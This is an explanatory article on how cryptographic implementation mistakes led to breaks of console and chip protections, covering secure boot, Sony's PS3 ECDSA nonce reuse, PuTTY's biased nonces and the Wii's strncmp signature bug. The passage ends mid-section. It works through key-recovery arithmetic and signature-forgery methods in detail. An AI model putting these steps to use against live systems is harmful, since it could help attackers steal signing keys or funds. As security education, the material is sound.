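# Cryptographic implementation mistakes as a cause of hardware protection breaks

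## How a chip decides which software to run, and how that decision can fail

Game consoles, phones, payment cards and many processors run only software that their maker has approved. They also hold secrets that the maker wants to keep from everyone, including the buyer, such as the keys that unlock games and films. Both protections rest on cryptography, the mathematics of hiding data and proving where it came from. Since about 2000, hobbyists and researchers have defeated many of these protections, often because engineers had used a sound algorithm wrongly. The engineers repeated a number that had to be new each time, compared a signature with the wrong function, or left a key in memory that an attacker could read.

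A cryptographic implementation mistake is an error in how people choose, combine or code a sound algorithm, or in how they supply it with keys. Attackers also break hardware protections by exploiting ordinary programming bugs unrelated to cryptography and by attacking chips physically with probes and voltage pulses, though a popular view is that cryptographic mistakes are the main cause. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of who the attacker is and what happens just after a chip powers on.

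### The owner as adversary

Security on a personal computer usually protects an honest owner from strangers. Console makers instead design their systems mainly to be locked down against the user, as console researchers Specter and ChendoChap explain in Help Net Security's *Inside console security*.

The same problem arose earlier with smart cards, which are plastic cards with a small computer inside. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) looked at systems in which one party owns the data on a card and another party carries the card. If a card stores money and its holder can change the balance, the holder can in effect create money. Such an attacker can take the card into a laboratory, run any experiment on it, and destroy a few cards to find out how they work. The attacker also has no deadline, because people keep a card or console for years.

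Console makers often sell their hardware below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. According to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a conference report by the firmware company 3mdeb, Microsoft's Tony Chen told the audience that only the processor chip deserved trust, because its circuits are too small for anyone to alter at a reasonable cost. The Xbox One's designers assumed that an attacker controlled every pin and wire outside the chip. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) says the processor cannot trust even the contents of the console's working memory. Microsoft aimed only to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

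### A secure start-up, step by step

If nothing outside the processor can be trusted, the processor must check each program before running it, and the first check has to come from something the owner cannot change. Most protected chips do this in roughly the same way. The sequence below follows the one that the chip maker Espressif documents in *Secure Boot V2*.

1. Power comes on and the processor runs the boot ROM. The manufacturer fixes this code in the silicon, so an attacker cannot rewrite it, and neither can the manufacturer. The boot ROM reads a fuse, a bit that the factory can set once and nobody can reset, which switches the checks on.
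2. The boot ROM loads the next program, the bootloader, from ordinary flash memory. Attached to it are a digital signature and the maker's public key.
3. The boot ROM computes a hash of that public key and compares it with a hash stored in fuses. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, made so that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. An owner can put a different key into flash memory, but its hash will not match the fuses.
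4. The boot ROM computes a hash of the bootloader.
5. Using the public key, it checks that the signature belongs to that hash.
6. If everything matches, the processor jumps to the bootloader. If anything fails, the start-up stops.

The bootloader then checks the next program the same way, and so on up to the application, in a sequence called the chain of trust. Storing a hash of the key in the chip's fuses, instead of the key itself, saves space. Espressif's keys, for example, are 3,072 bits long, while their hashes are 256 bits.

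A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Nintendo's Wii, released in 2006, uses the RSA method. In *Console Hacking 2008*, marcan and bushing (2008) of Team Twiizers, a group that broke the console, briefly explain the arithmetic. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. To sign a program, Nintendo hashes it, puts a constant pattern called padding in front of the hash to get a number p, and computes the signature s = p^d mod n, the remainder after dividing p^d by n. The console computes s^e mod n, which turns a genuine signature back into p, and compares the result with the p it calculates from the program. Nobody knows a practical way to find a signature for a chosen, properly padded p without d.

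The RSA signature check ends in a comparison and a conditional jump. An attacker who can make the comparison return "equal", or make the processor skip it, does not need to break RSA.

Designers vary this scheme, which affects whether errors can be fixed later. The Wii's boot ROM, which is only about 1.5 kilobytes long, checks the second program, boot1, by comparing its hash with one burned into the chip at the factory. This takes less code than a signature check, but it makes boot1 as unchangeable as the boot ROM, because any corrected version would have a different hash. A break that exploits an error in either program is unpatchable, meaning that no software update can repair consoles already sold. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) puts the number of Wiis with a vulnerable bootloader at 30 million out of 73 million.

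The checks must also run every time the software starts. The Wii verified some of its software only at installation, which marcan and bushing list among its faults. Anyone who could write directly to the flash memory could alter a program after it had passed the check.

### Secrets that the device has to carry

A chip can check a signature without holding a secret. In the scheme that Espressif documents, the private key stays on a server and the device never accesses it, so an owner who takes the chip apart will not find the key needed to sign software. Signature checking would be enough if hardware protection only had to refuse unapproved programs.

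They also encrypt games and system software to prevent copying. The console must decrypt them to run them, so it must contain the key. Bulk encryption of this sort uses a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts. A message authentication code (MAC) also uses the same key for both sides of its job. It is a tag computed from data and a shared secret key, and it proves that the data came from someone who holds the key. Anyone who can check a MAC can therefore also forge one. Gutmann (2016) points out in *Crypto Won't Save You Either* that Canon used a kind of MAC called HMAC to authenticate photographs and stored the shared key in the camera's own software.

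Engineers choose symmetric methods because they are simple and fast. The first Xbox, released in 2001, kept its hidden start-up code in 512 bytes. Andrew Huang, who took the console apart as a student, thought it hard or impossible to fit a public-key check into that space alongside the code's other tasks. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) also identifies a drawback of the symmetric approach, which is that Microsoft shipped many identical machines containing the same secret.

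A global key is a secret shared by every device of a model. It exposes the model to a class break, in which a break found on one device works on all the others. A per-device key limits the damage to one machine. The Wii had both, with a global "common key" for decrypting software and separate keys for each console's own storage. Global keys also undermine a budget like Microsoft's $600, because one attacker may spend far more than that to extract the key, and everyone else then gets it for free. Microsoft seems to have seen the danger, since according to 3mdeb the Xbox One's global key is accessible only while the boot ROM runs.

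Some methods also need a nonce, a number that must be used only once. In ECDSA, the signature method that Sony chose for the PlayStation 3, the nonce must also be secret and unpredictable, and a signer who uses the same nonce twice reveals the private key.

### Five classes of failure

The start-up sequence and its keys can fail in five broad ways.

- (a) The algorithm itself gives way. Mathematicians find a shortcut, or computers become fast enough to work out the key. RSA's inventors estimated that factoring a 129-digit test number would take 40 quadrillion years; thousands of cooperating computers did it in the 1990s, as Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, recounts.
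- (b) Engineers choose, combine or code a sound algorithm wrongly. Google's Chromecast, in Gutmann's list of examples, carefully verified the signature on its software and then ignored the result that the checking function returned.
- (c) Someone makes, stores or shares keys wrongly. Apple's AirPort Express signed data with a 2,048-bit RSA key, and attackers recovered the private half from the device's own software.
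- (d) A bug sits elsewhere in the software. It may be a memory-safety bug, where input overwrites memory that it should not reach, or an error of logic. A signature proves who issued a program and that nobody has changed it since, but a properly signed program can still be full of holes. Team Twiizers ran their own code on the Wii through a saved game that overflowed a buffer in a Zelda title.
- (e) The attacker works on the hardware. Fault injection, or glitching, disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or reset line so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. Side channels leak information through timing, power use or emissions. Bus tapping means listening to the wires between chips. The Xbox One's boot ROM eventually fell to two precisely timed drops in voltage, in an attack that Schneier describes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

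Cryptographic implementation mistakes are classes (b) and (c). Class (a) does not count because the fault is in the mathematics, and classes (d) and (e) do not count because the cryptography may be correct.

The borders are less tidy than the list. On the first Xbox the hidden start-up code, with the global decryption key inside it, travelled unencrypted from a support chip to the processor. Microsoft relied on the speed of the connection to keep eavesdroppers out. Huang soldered a home-made circuit board onto it, recorded the traffic and found the key, in three weeks of spare time and at about $50 a board. That is bus tapping, class (e), if one asks how the attacker got in. If one asks what the engineers should have done differently, it is a key mistake, class (c). Huang's own remedy was to trust no connection at all and to put a public-key signature check in the hidden code. The same circuit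 board would then have revealed how the start-up worked, but no key with which to run other software. (An attacker could still have tried to alter programs in memory after the check, which Huang considered possible but difficult.)

There is no neutral answer. The same ambiguity arose with the Wii, where marcan and bushing reached the keys by interfering with the address lines of a memory chip. That is a physical attack by any standard, but they filed the readable keys under "Crypto Problems". Anyone who wants to know which class of failure dominates needs to specify which of the two questions they are asking, because some of the most famous breaks fall into a different class depending on the question.

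### "Bypassed, not penetrated"

The best-known statement behind the thesis comes from Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA. In June 2003 the three gave lectures for the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A slide from Shamir's lecture, "Cryptology: A Status Report", lists three laws of security, the third of which is "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces the slide. In Kabay's account, Shamir added that he knew of no major security failure in which the attackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis, the mathematical breaking of codes, and that they usually had much easier methods.

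Gutmann applies the remark to hardware. The PlayStation 3, the Wii, the Xbox and the Xbox 360 all used extensive cryptography, and attackers got past it on all four without having to break an algorithm. He also cites a case from e-mail. In late 2012 researchers noticed that some 12,000 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and PayPal, were signing their mail with weak keys. About 4,000 of them used keys so short that a single person could have broken them. By Gutmann's account nobody bothered, because there were so many simpler ways around the signatures. The case suggests that attackers will leave even weak cryptography alone when there is an easier way in, though an absence of known attacks is not strong evidence, and forging mail differs from breaking into consoles.

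Shamir's law describes where attackers prefer to spend their effort. Shamir did not claim that algorithms are safe, and on another slide in the same lecture he predicted that some public-key schemes and key sizes would be broken within a few years.

Shamir's claim is also broader than the thesis about implementation mistakes. An attacker can bypass the cryptography through a repeated nonce, a buffer overflow in a game or a well-timed voltage pulse. Several of Gutmann's console examples are physical attacks, including a glitch on the Xbox 360 that made a hash comparison succeed when it should have failed. If Shamir is right, class (a) is rare, but his claim doesn't show how the breaks divide among the other four classes.

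The second slogan comes closer. In 2008, marcan and bushing gave a talk on the Wii subtitled "Is implementation the enemy of design?" In the conference programme, they called the design impressive and blamed flaws in the implementation, "both subtle and severe", for leaving the console easy to hack. But they meant implementation in general. Besides the crypto problems, their closing slides list faults in the interface between the Wii's two processors, such as private system functions that any game could call, and procedural failings, such as long testing cycles and perhaps poor communication between two software teams. The interface faults are ordinary logic errors and belong to class (d). The claim that mistakes with cryptography and keys cause most of the damage is therefore narrower than either slogan, and someone could agree with Shamir or Team Twiizers without accepting it.

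## The PlayStation 3: a repeated random number gives away the signing key

Sony's PlayStation 3 is the best-known example supporting the narrower claim. Sony signed the console's software with ECDSA but reused the nonce, so anyone who could read two signatures could calculate the private key. Attackers still needed most of a year and a series of other breaks, most of them unrelated to cryptography, to reach those signatures.

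### How two signatures reveal the key

ECDSA uses a kind of addition defined on the points of an elliptic curve. The curve, a starting point G and a large prime number N are public. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point kG, the sum of k copies of G. Nobody knows a practical way to compute k from kG.

To sign data whose hash is e, the signer picks a nonce m and computes two numbers, which bushing and colleagues write as follows in their slides:

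R = x-coordinate of mG

S = (e + kR) / m (mod N)

The signature is the pair R and S. Dividing by m here means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with m leaves a remainder of 1 after division by N. (Many textbooks use the letter k for the nonce instead of the private key.)

An attacker knows R, S and e. The equation for R is no help, because getting m out of mG is the hard problem on which the whole method rests. The equation for S is ordinary arithmetic, but it has two unknowns, k and m. Another signature with a fresh nonce adds one equation and one more unknown, so the attacker gains nothing. If the signer uses the same m again, R comes out the same as well, and the attacker has two equations with only two unknowns:

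S1 = (e1 + kR) / m

S2 = (e2 + kR) / m

Subtracting one from the other removes kR and leaves S1 − S2 = (e1 − e2) / m. The nonce and then the private key follow:

m = (e1 − e2) / (S1 − S2)

k = (m·S1 − e1) / R

A small example with N = 101 shows every step. The private key is k = 37, the nonce is m = 23, and R is set to 58 instead of being computed from a curve. The signer signs two programs with hashes e1 = 10 and e2 = 77.

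1. kR = 37 × 58 = 2,146, which leaves 25 after division by 101.
2. The inverse of 23 is 22, because 23 × 22 = 506 = 5 × 101 + 1.
3. S1 = (10 + 25) × 22 = 770, which leaves 63.
4. S2 = (77 + 25) × 22. Since 102 leaves 1, S2 = 22.

The attacker sees the signatures (58, 63) and (58, 22), notices that 58 appears twice, and works backwards.

1. e1 − e2 = −67, which is the same as 34 modulo 101. S1 − S2 = 41.
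2. The inverse of 41 is 69, because 41 × 69 = 2,829 = 28 × 101 + 1. So m = 34 × 69 = 2,346, which leaves 23.
3. m·S1 − e1 = 23 × 63 − 10 = 1,439, which leaves 25.
4. The inverse of 58 is 54, because 58 × 54 = 3,132 = 31 × 101 + 1. So k = 25 × 54 = 1,350, which leaves 37.

With numbers of realistic size a computer does the same thing in well under a second. A longer key would not have helped Sony.

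### Four years unbroken

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, and by December 2010 Sony had sold more than 35 million. In *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), the transcript of a Chaos Communication Congress talk, Michael Steil presents statistics on how long consoles lasted before being broken: one month for the Wii, four months for the first Xbox, twelve months for the Xbox 360 and four years for the PlayStation 3.

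Steil's explanation was that Sony had let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. Hobbyists usually break consoles to run their own programs, and on the PlayStation 3 they already could. Steil counted twelve months from when Sony closed the system to when it was hacked, the same as for the Xbox 360. Steil conceded that correlation is not causation, and the hackers had an interest in blaming Sony's policy. But the order of events fits the explanation. In 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS, and the serious attacks began a few months later.

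George Hotz, known as Geohot, who had earlier hacked the iPhone, published the first of these attacks in January 2010. It targeted the hypervisor, the program that controls which parts of memory an operating system can access.

1. Linux, running under OtherOS, asked the hypervisor for a block of memory. The hypervisor granted access by adding an entry to a page table, a list of who may use what.
2. Linux gave the block back, and the hypervisor tried to delete the entry. At that moment Hotz sent a voltage pulse into the memory's wiring, so the deletion failed.
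3. The hypervisor now treated the block as free, while Linux could still read and write it.
4. Linux asked for a new address space, which needed a page table of its own. With luck, the hypervisor put that table in the same block.
5. Linux edited the table to give itself access to the hypervisor's own memory.

This was fault injection, hardware class (e) in the scheme above, and it involved no cryptographic error. Experts disagreed about how much it mattered. In Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit*, the cryptographer Nate Lawson noted that the pulse did not need very precise timing. He thought someone might package the attack as a cheap add-on chip, but considered it more likely that people would study the exposed hypervisor and find a software bug to use instead. The speakers at the 2010 congress called the glitch academic because it needed awkward hardware, often failed, and left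 people with a copy of the hypervisor they did not know how to use.

Sony removed Linux from the older consoles too, giving security as a reason. According to PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), owners could refuse the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online network and to any game or film that required the newer software. The removal gave the people most able to attack the console a grievance against Sony.

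### From the USB port to the loader keys

Later in 2010 an unknown group began selling PSJailbreak, a USB stick that posed as a hub with several devices attached. When a USB device is connected, the console reads the first few bytes of its description to get the description's length, then reads the whole description. One of the fake devices gave a normal length the first time and zero the second time. The console's operating system therefore never copied the description, but still edited the memory where it should have been. That memory held bytes left over from another fake device, which after the edit looked like a description 12,212 bytes long. The operating system skipped that many bytes before writing its next piece of data, which landed well beyond the end of the buffer and overwrote a pointer to the code it runs when a device is unplugged. The stick then simulated unplugging the device,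 which made the operating system use the overwritten pointer.

This memory-safety bug gave the attackers control of the operating system, which Sony called GameOS or lv2, but not of the hypervisor or the separate processor core that handled the keys. They could still copy games because the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, unlike the Xbox 360's, did not require code to be signed before it ran.

After Sony closed the hole, people found a way to go back to the older software through a service mode that Sony's repair centres opened with a USB dongle. The dongle authenticated itself with an HMAC, so every console had to hold the same secret as the dongle. Attackers who already controlled a console read out the secret and made their own dongles, then used a leaked service program to reinstall the vulnerable version. Using an HMAC was a cryptographic mistake that contributed to this attack. If the dongle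 had used a public-key signature instead, the console would have needed only the public key, which can't be used to make a dongle.

Several members of the team that had broken the Wii, now called fail0verflow, used the USB bug to run Linux again and to control the console from a PC. They found that the security core would decrypt any Sony program on request, so they could read most of the software even though they did not yet have the keys.

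When Sony's security core ran a loader, a small program that decrypts and checks other programs, its private memory was closed to the rest of the console except for a narrow shared window. The revocation list, which names old software versions that the console should refuse, passed through this window. The loader correctly copied the list into private memory before checking its signature, so that nobody could alter the list between the check and its use. But it took the length of the copy from the list itself and set no upper limit. The loader's own code lay just after the space for the list, so Fail0verflow could use a list with a false length to overwrite that code with their own before the signature check. Their code then sent out the keys for AES, the symmetric cipher that protected Sony's software.

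Sony had encrypted the signatures along with the header of each program, so the team could not read them until this point. The same R appeared in signature after signature. By the talk on 29 December 2010, the team had calculated private keys for lv2, revocation lists and installation packages, among others. They still lacked the keys for the hypervisor and for games, whose loaders they had not yet read.

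They showed the break but did not release the keys, according to The Register's *Sony sues PlayStation 3 'hackers'* (2011). Hotz published the console's root key four days after the talk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

### What Sony seems to have misunderstood

Sony seems to have created m, the supposedly random number, along with each signing key and stored the two together. After Grieu (2010) brought the break to a cryptography newsgroup in *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*, Jean-Marc Desperrier passed on the observation that each loader's key had its own m, which stayed the same across different versions of the loader, "almost as if they treated 'm' as one of the parameters of the key." A faulty random number generator would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Bruce Schneier's first comment, in Schneier on Security's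 *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (2011), was that Sony had paid too little attention to its generator. A reader replied that Sony had apparently used a fixed constant and no generator, which fits the evidence better.

If so, the engineers got the equations right but missed a condition on one of the inputs. Such an error does not disturb normal operation, because every signature made with a fixed m passes verification. Another member of the newsgroup pointed out that comparing two signatures would have revealed it. Sony made a related error with the hard disk. It encrypted every sector with the same key and the same initialisation vector, a number that should make each encryption different. Owners could copy an encrypted part of the disk over the sectors of a film they had stored, play the "film", and receive the decrypted data.

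This kind of mistake does more damage with ECDSA than with RSA. The cryptographer Adam Langley explains on his blog, ImperialViolet (2013), that when a machine's source of random numbers fails, messages the owner encrypts with RSA during that time become readable, but a single signature made with DSA, the older relative of ECDSA, reveals the private key. Peter Gutmann called both DSA and ECDSA "extremely brittle" in the newsgroup. Grieu replied that a single arithmetic error during a common shortcut for RSA signing can also reveal the key.

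### What an update could repair

Fail0verflow's slides list which of the console's programs Sony could update and which it could revoke, so that consoles would reject the old version.

| Program | Job | Could Sony update it? | Could Sony revoke old versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | starts lv0 | no | no |
| lv0 | starts the hypervisor | yes | no |
| metldr | runs the other loaders | no | no |
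| lv1ldr | decrypts the hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv1 | hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv2ldr | decrypts the operating system | yes | no |
| lv2 | operating system | yes | yes |
| appldr | decrypts games | yes | yes |

The USB bug was in lv2, so Sony could release a corrected version and disallow the old one, which it did within weeks. Removing OtherOS was an equally simple fix for Hotz's glitch attack, because the attack started from Linux.

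The copying bug in lv2ldr was harder to repair. Sony could supply a corrected loader but could not make consoles refuse the faulty one, and an owner able to write to the flash memory could put it back. Sony's specification included revocation, but it was weak because the console read its start-up programs from flash, ran them, and then read them again to verify them. An attacker could supply an old version for the first reading and the current one for the second. The slides therefore describe the chain of trust as broken for every console already sold, even before they cover the ECDSA mistake.

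Anyone with the private keys could sign a program and the console would accept it as Sony's, so an attacker did not need to exploit a bug. Sony could not replace metldr, the program that checked the loaders' signatures, on existing consoles because each console's copy was encrypted with a key unique to that machine. It also could not simply make consoles reject the exposed keys, because its own older software was signed with them. Owners could now install unofficial system software from an ordinary memory stick, without modifying hardware or buying a special USB stick.

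On 6 January 2011 Sony promised to "fix the issues through network updates", in a statement printed in Game Informer's *Sony Responds To PS3 Hackers* (2011). A member of fail0verflow had told the BBC that only new hardware could fix them, according to VideoGamer's *Sony*. Sony tried both. Firmware 3.56, released at the end of the month, changed most of the keys and reportedly used proper random numbers, according to Geeky Gadgets' *PS3 Firmware 3.56 Hacked in Less Than a Day* (2011). The hacker Youness Alaoui unpacked it within hours but does not appear to have published its signing keys, although Make's *New PS3 firmware hacked within hours* reported otherwise. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, a 2012 technical analysis, found that consoles with firmware 3.56 or later could not run any unofficial code. According to the same analysis, firmware 3.60 then stopped relying on metldr and blacklisted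 the signatures made with fail0verflow's tools. A revised console had a new metldr key.

Sony also sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in January, and in February it threatened owners of modified consoles with permanent exclusion from its network, as Engadget's *Sony releases statement on PS3 hacking, surprisingly comes out against it* (2011) reports. In April it announced a settlement with Hotz in PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011).

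So fail0verflow's "no way back" was true of consoles that stayed on firmware 3.55 or earlier, but too pessimistic about those whose owners installed the updates. A later leak shows roughly how much damage the repeated nonce did on its own. In 2012 hackers released the key that decrypts lv0. Sony could not change this key because every console needs it to read any update, so attackers could now read all of Sony's future system software. But they could not sign anything for the newer firmware, so GamesIndustry.biz expected the loss to piracy to be limited. If Sony had used a fresh nonce for each signature, the 2010 break would probably have been more like this, with attackers able to read the software and use a loader exploit on some consoles, but unable to sign software as Sony.

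The PlayStation 3 break resulted from both a memory-safety bug and a cryptographic mistake. The bug, in a loader, let the attackers in, and without it Sony's encryption might have hidden the repeated R for years. The cryptographic mistake turned a technical break into one that any owner could use.

### Taking the choice of nonce away from chance

The usual remedy is to calculate the nonce instead of drawing it at random. RFC 6979, *Deterministic DSA and ECDSA* (Pornin, 2013), sets out the standard method. The signer feeds the private key and the hash of the message into a generator built from HMAC and takes as many bits as N has. If the result is zero, or is N or more, the signer discards it and generates another, so that every permitted value is equally likely. Outsiders cannot predict the nonce because they lack the private key. Different messages get unrelated nonces. Signing the same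 message again repeats the whole signature along with the nonce, so the attacker gets no second equation. Devices check these signatures as before, so a manufacturer can adopt the method without changing anything it has already sold.

EdDSA, a newer signature scheme whose most common form is Ed25519, included this idea from the start. Its signing equation is S = m + hk, where h is a hash of R together with the public key and the message. The signer computes m from the message and a secret, so an implementation that follows the specification needs no random numbers after creating the key.

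Both methods still fail if something else in the signing equation changes while the nonce stays the same. *Explaining The Chalkias Ed25519 Vulnerability* (2022) describes a flaw that Konstantinos Chalkias found in a range of Ed25519 libraries, whose signing functions accepted the public key as a separate input. If an attacker could get a program to sign one message twice with two different public keys, h changed and m stayed the same, and the private key was (S1 − S2) / (h1 − h2). The security firm Zellic found the same error in the blockchain project Babylon, which used RFC 6979 for adaptor signatures, which the signer locks with somebody else's encryption key. Zellic's *Nonce reuse in adaptor signatures allows recovering signing key* explains that the software derived the nonce from the private key and the message but left out the encryption key, so two signatures on one message, locked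 with different encryption keys, exposed the private key.

Deterministic signing also inherently makes fault injection easier. In the toy example, suppose a smart card signs the hash 10 and returns S = 63. The attacker asks it to sign the same message again and glitches the chip after it has derived m = 23 but before it uses the hash, so that 10 turns into 77. The card returns 22, and the attacker has the same pair of equations as before. (An attacker who does not know the new hash can guess it and check each guess against the public key.) With a random nonce, the second signature would have used a new m and revealed nothing. Side-channel attacks become easier too, since an attacker can measure the same secret calculation many times and average out the noise.

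Hedged nonces avoid this problem because the signer derives them from fresh random bytes as well as the private key and the message. If the random number generator works, no two signing operations share a nonce, even for the same message, and the fault attack above does not work. If the generator fails and always returns the same bytes, hedging is no worse than the deterministic method. Hedging seems the better choice for any device that an attacker can physically control while it signs, such as a payment card. Sony signed its software on its own computers, which console owners could not reach with a voltage pulse, so deterministic nonces would have been enough.

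### Nonces that are only slightly predictable

A signer can also leak its private key without repeating a nonce. PuTTY, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, calculated its nonces from the private key and the message. According to LRQA's *Flaw in PuTTY P-521 ECDSA signature generation leaks SSH private keys*, its DSA code dates from 2001, long before RFC 6979. PuTTY's method derived each nonce from a 512-bit hash, which was long enough for most curves. The curve P-521 needs a 521-bit nonce, so the top nine bits were always zero. In a notice published by Openwall in April 2024, the flaw's discoverers reported that about 60 signatures were enough to recover the private key.

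The attack rearranges the same equation for S as m = e/S + k·(R/S), which gives the nonce for each signature under any guess at k. The right guess produces 60 nonces that all begin with nine zeros, while a wrong guess produces nonces scattered over the full range. There are too many possible values of k to try them all, but lattice reduction, a technique for finding unusually small solutions to a set of such equations, recovers the right one directly. Each signature reveals about nine bits of a 521-bit secret, and 521 divided by nine is roughly 58, which fits the number of signatures needed.

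This kind of error is harder to notice than Sony's because every R is different. The flaw was present in PuTTY versions 0.68 to 0.80 and in programs that included them, such as FileZilla and WinSCP. Help Net Security's *PuTTY vulnerability can be exploited to recover private keys (CVE-2024-31497)* reports that the developers switched to RFC 6979 in version 0.81. The update did not protect existing keys, because an attacker who had collected enough old signatures could still recover the private keys from them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cryptographic Vulnerability in PuTTY* makes this point and advises revoking every affected key. PuTTY's users could do that by deleting the old public key from their servers, but this is impossible on a console whose public key is stored in a program that nobody can update.

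Even a properly generated nonce can leak while the chip is using it. CRoCS's *Minerva* describes smart cards and software libraries whose signing time depended on the nonce's bit length, which let an attacker recover the private key after a few hundred to a few thousand signatures. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) mentions LadderLeak, an attack that needed less than one bit of information about each nonce. RFC 6979 and hedging do not prevent these leaks. The signing code has to take the same time for every nonce.

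### The mistake since 2025

The error still recurs, now mostly in cryptocurrency software, where a private key controls money directly and every signature is public. Elliptic, a JavaScript library for elliptic-curve cryptography, used the recommended remedy, deterministic nonces, but its code for them contained two mistakes. *WS-2025-0006* (2025) describes how the library converted a message into one format for the signing equation and another for deriving the nonce. An attacker could construct a malformed message that had a different value in the equation from an earlier message but produced the same nonce, and a single signature on it revealed the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14505* (2026) describes an error in how the library handled nonces that begin with zeros. The code miscalculated their length and cut part of them off, which could also expose the key under certain conditions.

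The theft of about $30 million from the South Korean exchange Upbit on 27 November 2025 may be the largest case, but the evidence is less certain. Upbit's operator later found a flaw in its wallet software that could have let outsiders infer private keys from public transactions. SC Media's *Crypto heist against Upbit linked to private key vulnerability* treats the flaw as the cause of the theft, but Crowdfund Insider's *Upbit Claims Audit of Recent Hack Identified Wallet Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that Upbit itself had not connected the two. Kim (2025), in *Upbit Hack Stemmed From High-Level Mathematical Exploit, Says Local Expert*, reports a Korean academic's informed guess that biased nonces were to blame. The stolen assets were on Solana, a blockchain that uses Ed25519, so a standard signing library should have prevented the problem. A custom library might not have, since home-made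 Ed25519 code can still repeat a nonce, as 세인 (2026) shows in *Solana Hot Wallet Private Key Extraction via Ed25519 Shared-R Vulnerability*.

Measurements of public blockchains suggest that such cases are not isolated. Jacquot and Donnet searched several blockchains and found many repeated nonces. Some signers had used the same nonce on two different blockchains, so checking only one would have missed the repetition. *Chain Reactions*, a 2026 paper, found systematic reuse among automated traders on the Polygon blockchain who bid against each other for a favourable place in the transaction order. These traders have less than a second to respond, and to save time they generated their nonces in predictable patterns. Anyone could recover their private keys from the public record with linear algebra.

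## Signature checks that accept forged software

Sony made its mistake while signing software, which exposed its private keys. Engineers can also make mistakes in the code that checks software on the device before running it. Because of such mistakes, the Wii, the Nintendo 3DS, the first Xbox and five generations of AMD processors accepted software that their makers had never approved, and the attackers did not need the makers' private keys.

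To check an RSA signature, the device hashes the software and decodes the signature s by computing s^e mod n. The result should be a block that contains padding followed by the signed hash, which the device compares with the hash it computed.

A mistake in any one of the three steps can let a forgery through. Nintendo made one on the Wii in what looks like the easiest step, comparing two hashes.

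### The Wii: a comparison that stops at zero

Team Twiizers read the Wii's system software out of memory with a hardware attack and found that it used a single function to compare all RSA signatures. The function decoded the signature into a 256-byte block, skipped the padding, and took the last 20 bytes, which should be the signed SHA-1 hash. It then called strncmp to compare these bytes with the hash it had computed itself.

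The C function strncmp compares text. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so if two inputs match up to and including a zero byte, strncmp stops there and reports that they are equal. This is correct for text, because the bytes after the zero aren't part of it. But any byte of a hash can be zero. Nintendo should have used memcmp, which compares a fixed number of bytes whatever their values.

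WiiBrew's *Signing bug*, an article on a hobbyists' wiki, calculates how much this helps a forger. If a genuine Nintendo signature contains a hash whose fourth byte is zero, an attacker who attaches that signature to other software needs that software's hash to match in only four bytes instead of 20. Changing unused bytes in the software until they match takes about 2^32 attempts, or less than half an hour on an ordinary computer. If the first byte is zero, it takes about 256 attempts.

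Because the Wii ignored the padding, an attacker didn't need a genuine signature. A signature of all zeros worked, since 0^e mod n is 0 for any e and n. The decoded block was then all zeros under any public key, including the 20 bytes that the console read as the signed hash. The strncmp function treats these zeros as equal to any hash that begins with a zero byte, as one hash in 256 does. The attacker could change a few unused bytes and recompute the SHA-1 hash until its first byte was zero, which took 256 attempts on average and only milliseconds on a computer. Changing a single byte was not always enough, because in 37% of cases none of its 256 possible values worked.

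Using strncmp to compare the hashes was the most serious mistake. According to marcan and bushing, ignoring the padding was a bad idea but did not break the security by itself. If Nintendo had checked the padding and still used strncmp, the all-zero signature would have failed. But about one genuine signature in 256 contains a hash that begins with a zero byte, and attackers could have reused any of those.

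The programmers may have misunderstood strncmp. On the iQue Player, an older Nintendo console for the Chinese market, strncmp behaved the way memcmp is supposed to, which, according to WiiBrew, suggests that the developers had confused the two functions before the Wii came out.

### Nintendo's ten months of repairs

With forged signatures, owners could install unsigned games, a modified system menu and their own versions of IOS, the operating system that checked the signatures. Nintendo could update IOS, but each console stored several versions of it for compatibility, and each game started the version it required. An attacker therefore needed only one version that had not been corrected.

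- **December 2007:** Hackers demonstrate unsigned code on the Wii for the first time.
- **21 March 2008:** Nintendo releases an optional fix, which marcan and bushing call nearly useless because it covers only one new version of IOS.
- **16 June 2008:** Nintendo fixes the version that the system menu uses. Attackers easily get around this.
- **23 October 2008:** Nintendo corrects nearly all versions. This works fairly well against the piracy of downloadable games.

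The updates missed one version, IOS16, which remained until Nintendo replaced it with an empty stub in a later system update, according to WiiBrew. The corrected code compares the two hashes byte by byte, without using strncmp or memcmp.

The same bug was in boot1, the program that checks the signature on the main loader, boot2. Nintendo could not fix it in consoles already sold, because each console accepts only the boot1 whose hash the factory burned into its chip. It could only put a corrected version into new consoles, and marcan and bushing complain that it took a year to do so. On consoles with the old version, an owner who can write to the flash memory can install a forged boot2, which runs before IOS and therefore before any of Nintendo's corrections take effect.

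### Forging a signature by taking a cube root

Ignoring the padding is harmless only if the public exponent e is large. Most RSA signatures use a format called PKCS#1 v1.5, in which the decoded block has to look like this:

00 01 FF FF … FF 00 [name of the hash algorithm, and the hash]

The block must contain at least eight FF bytes, and they must fill all the space left by the other parts. The part in brackets uses ASN.1, a general notation for structured data in which each item begins with its type and length. Only one block is correct for any given program.

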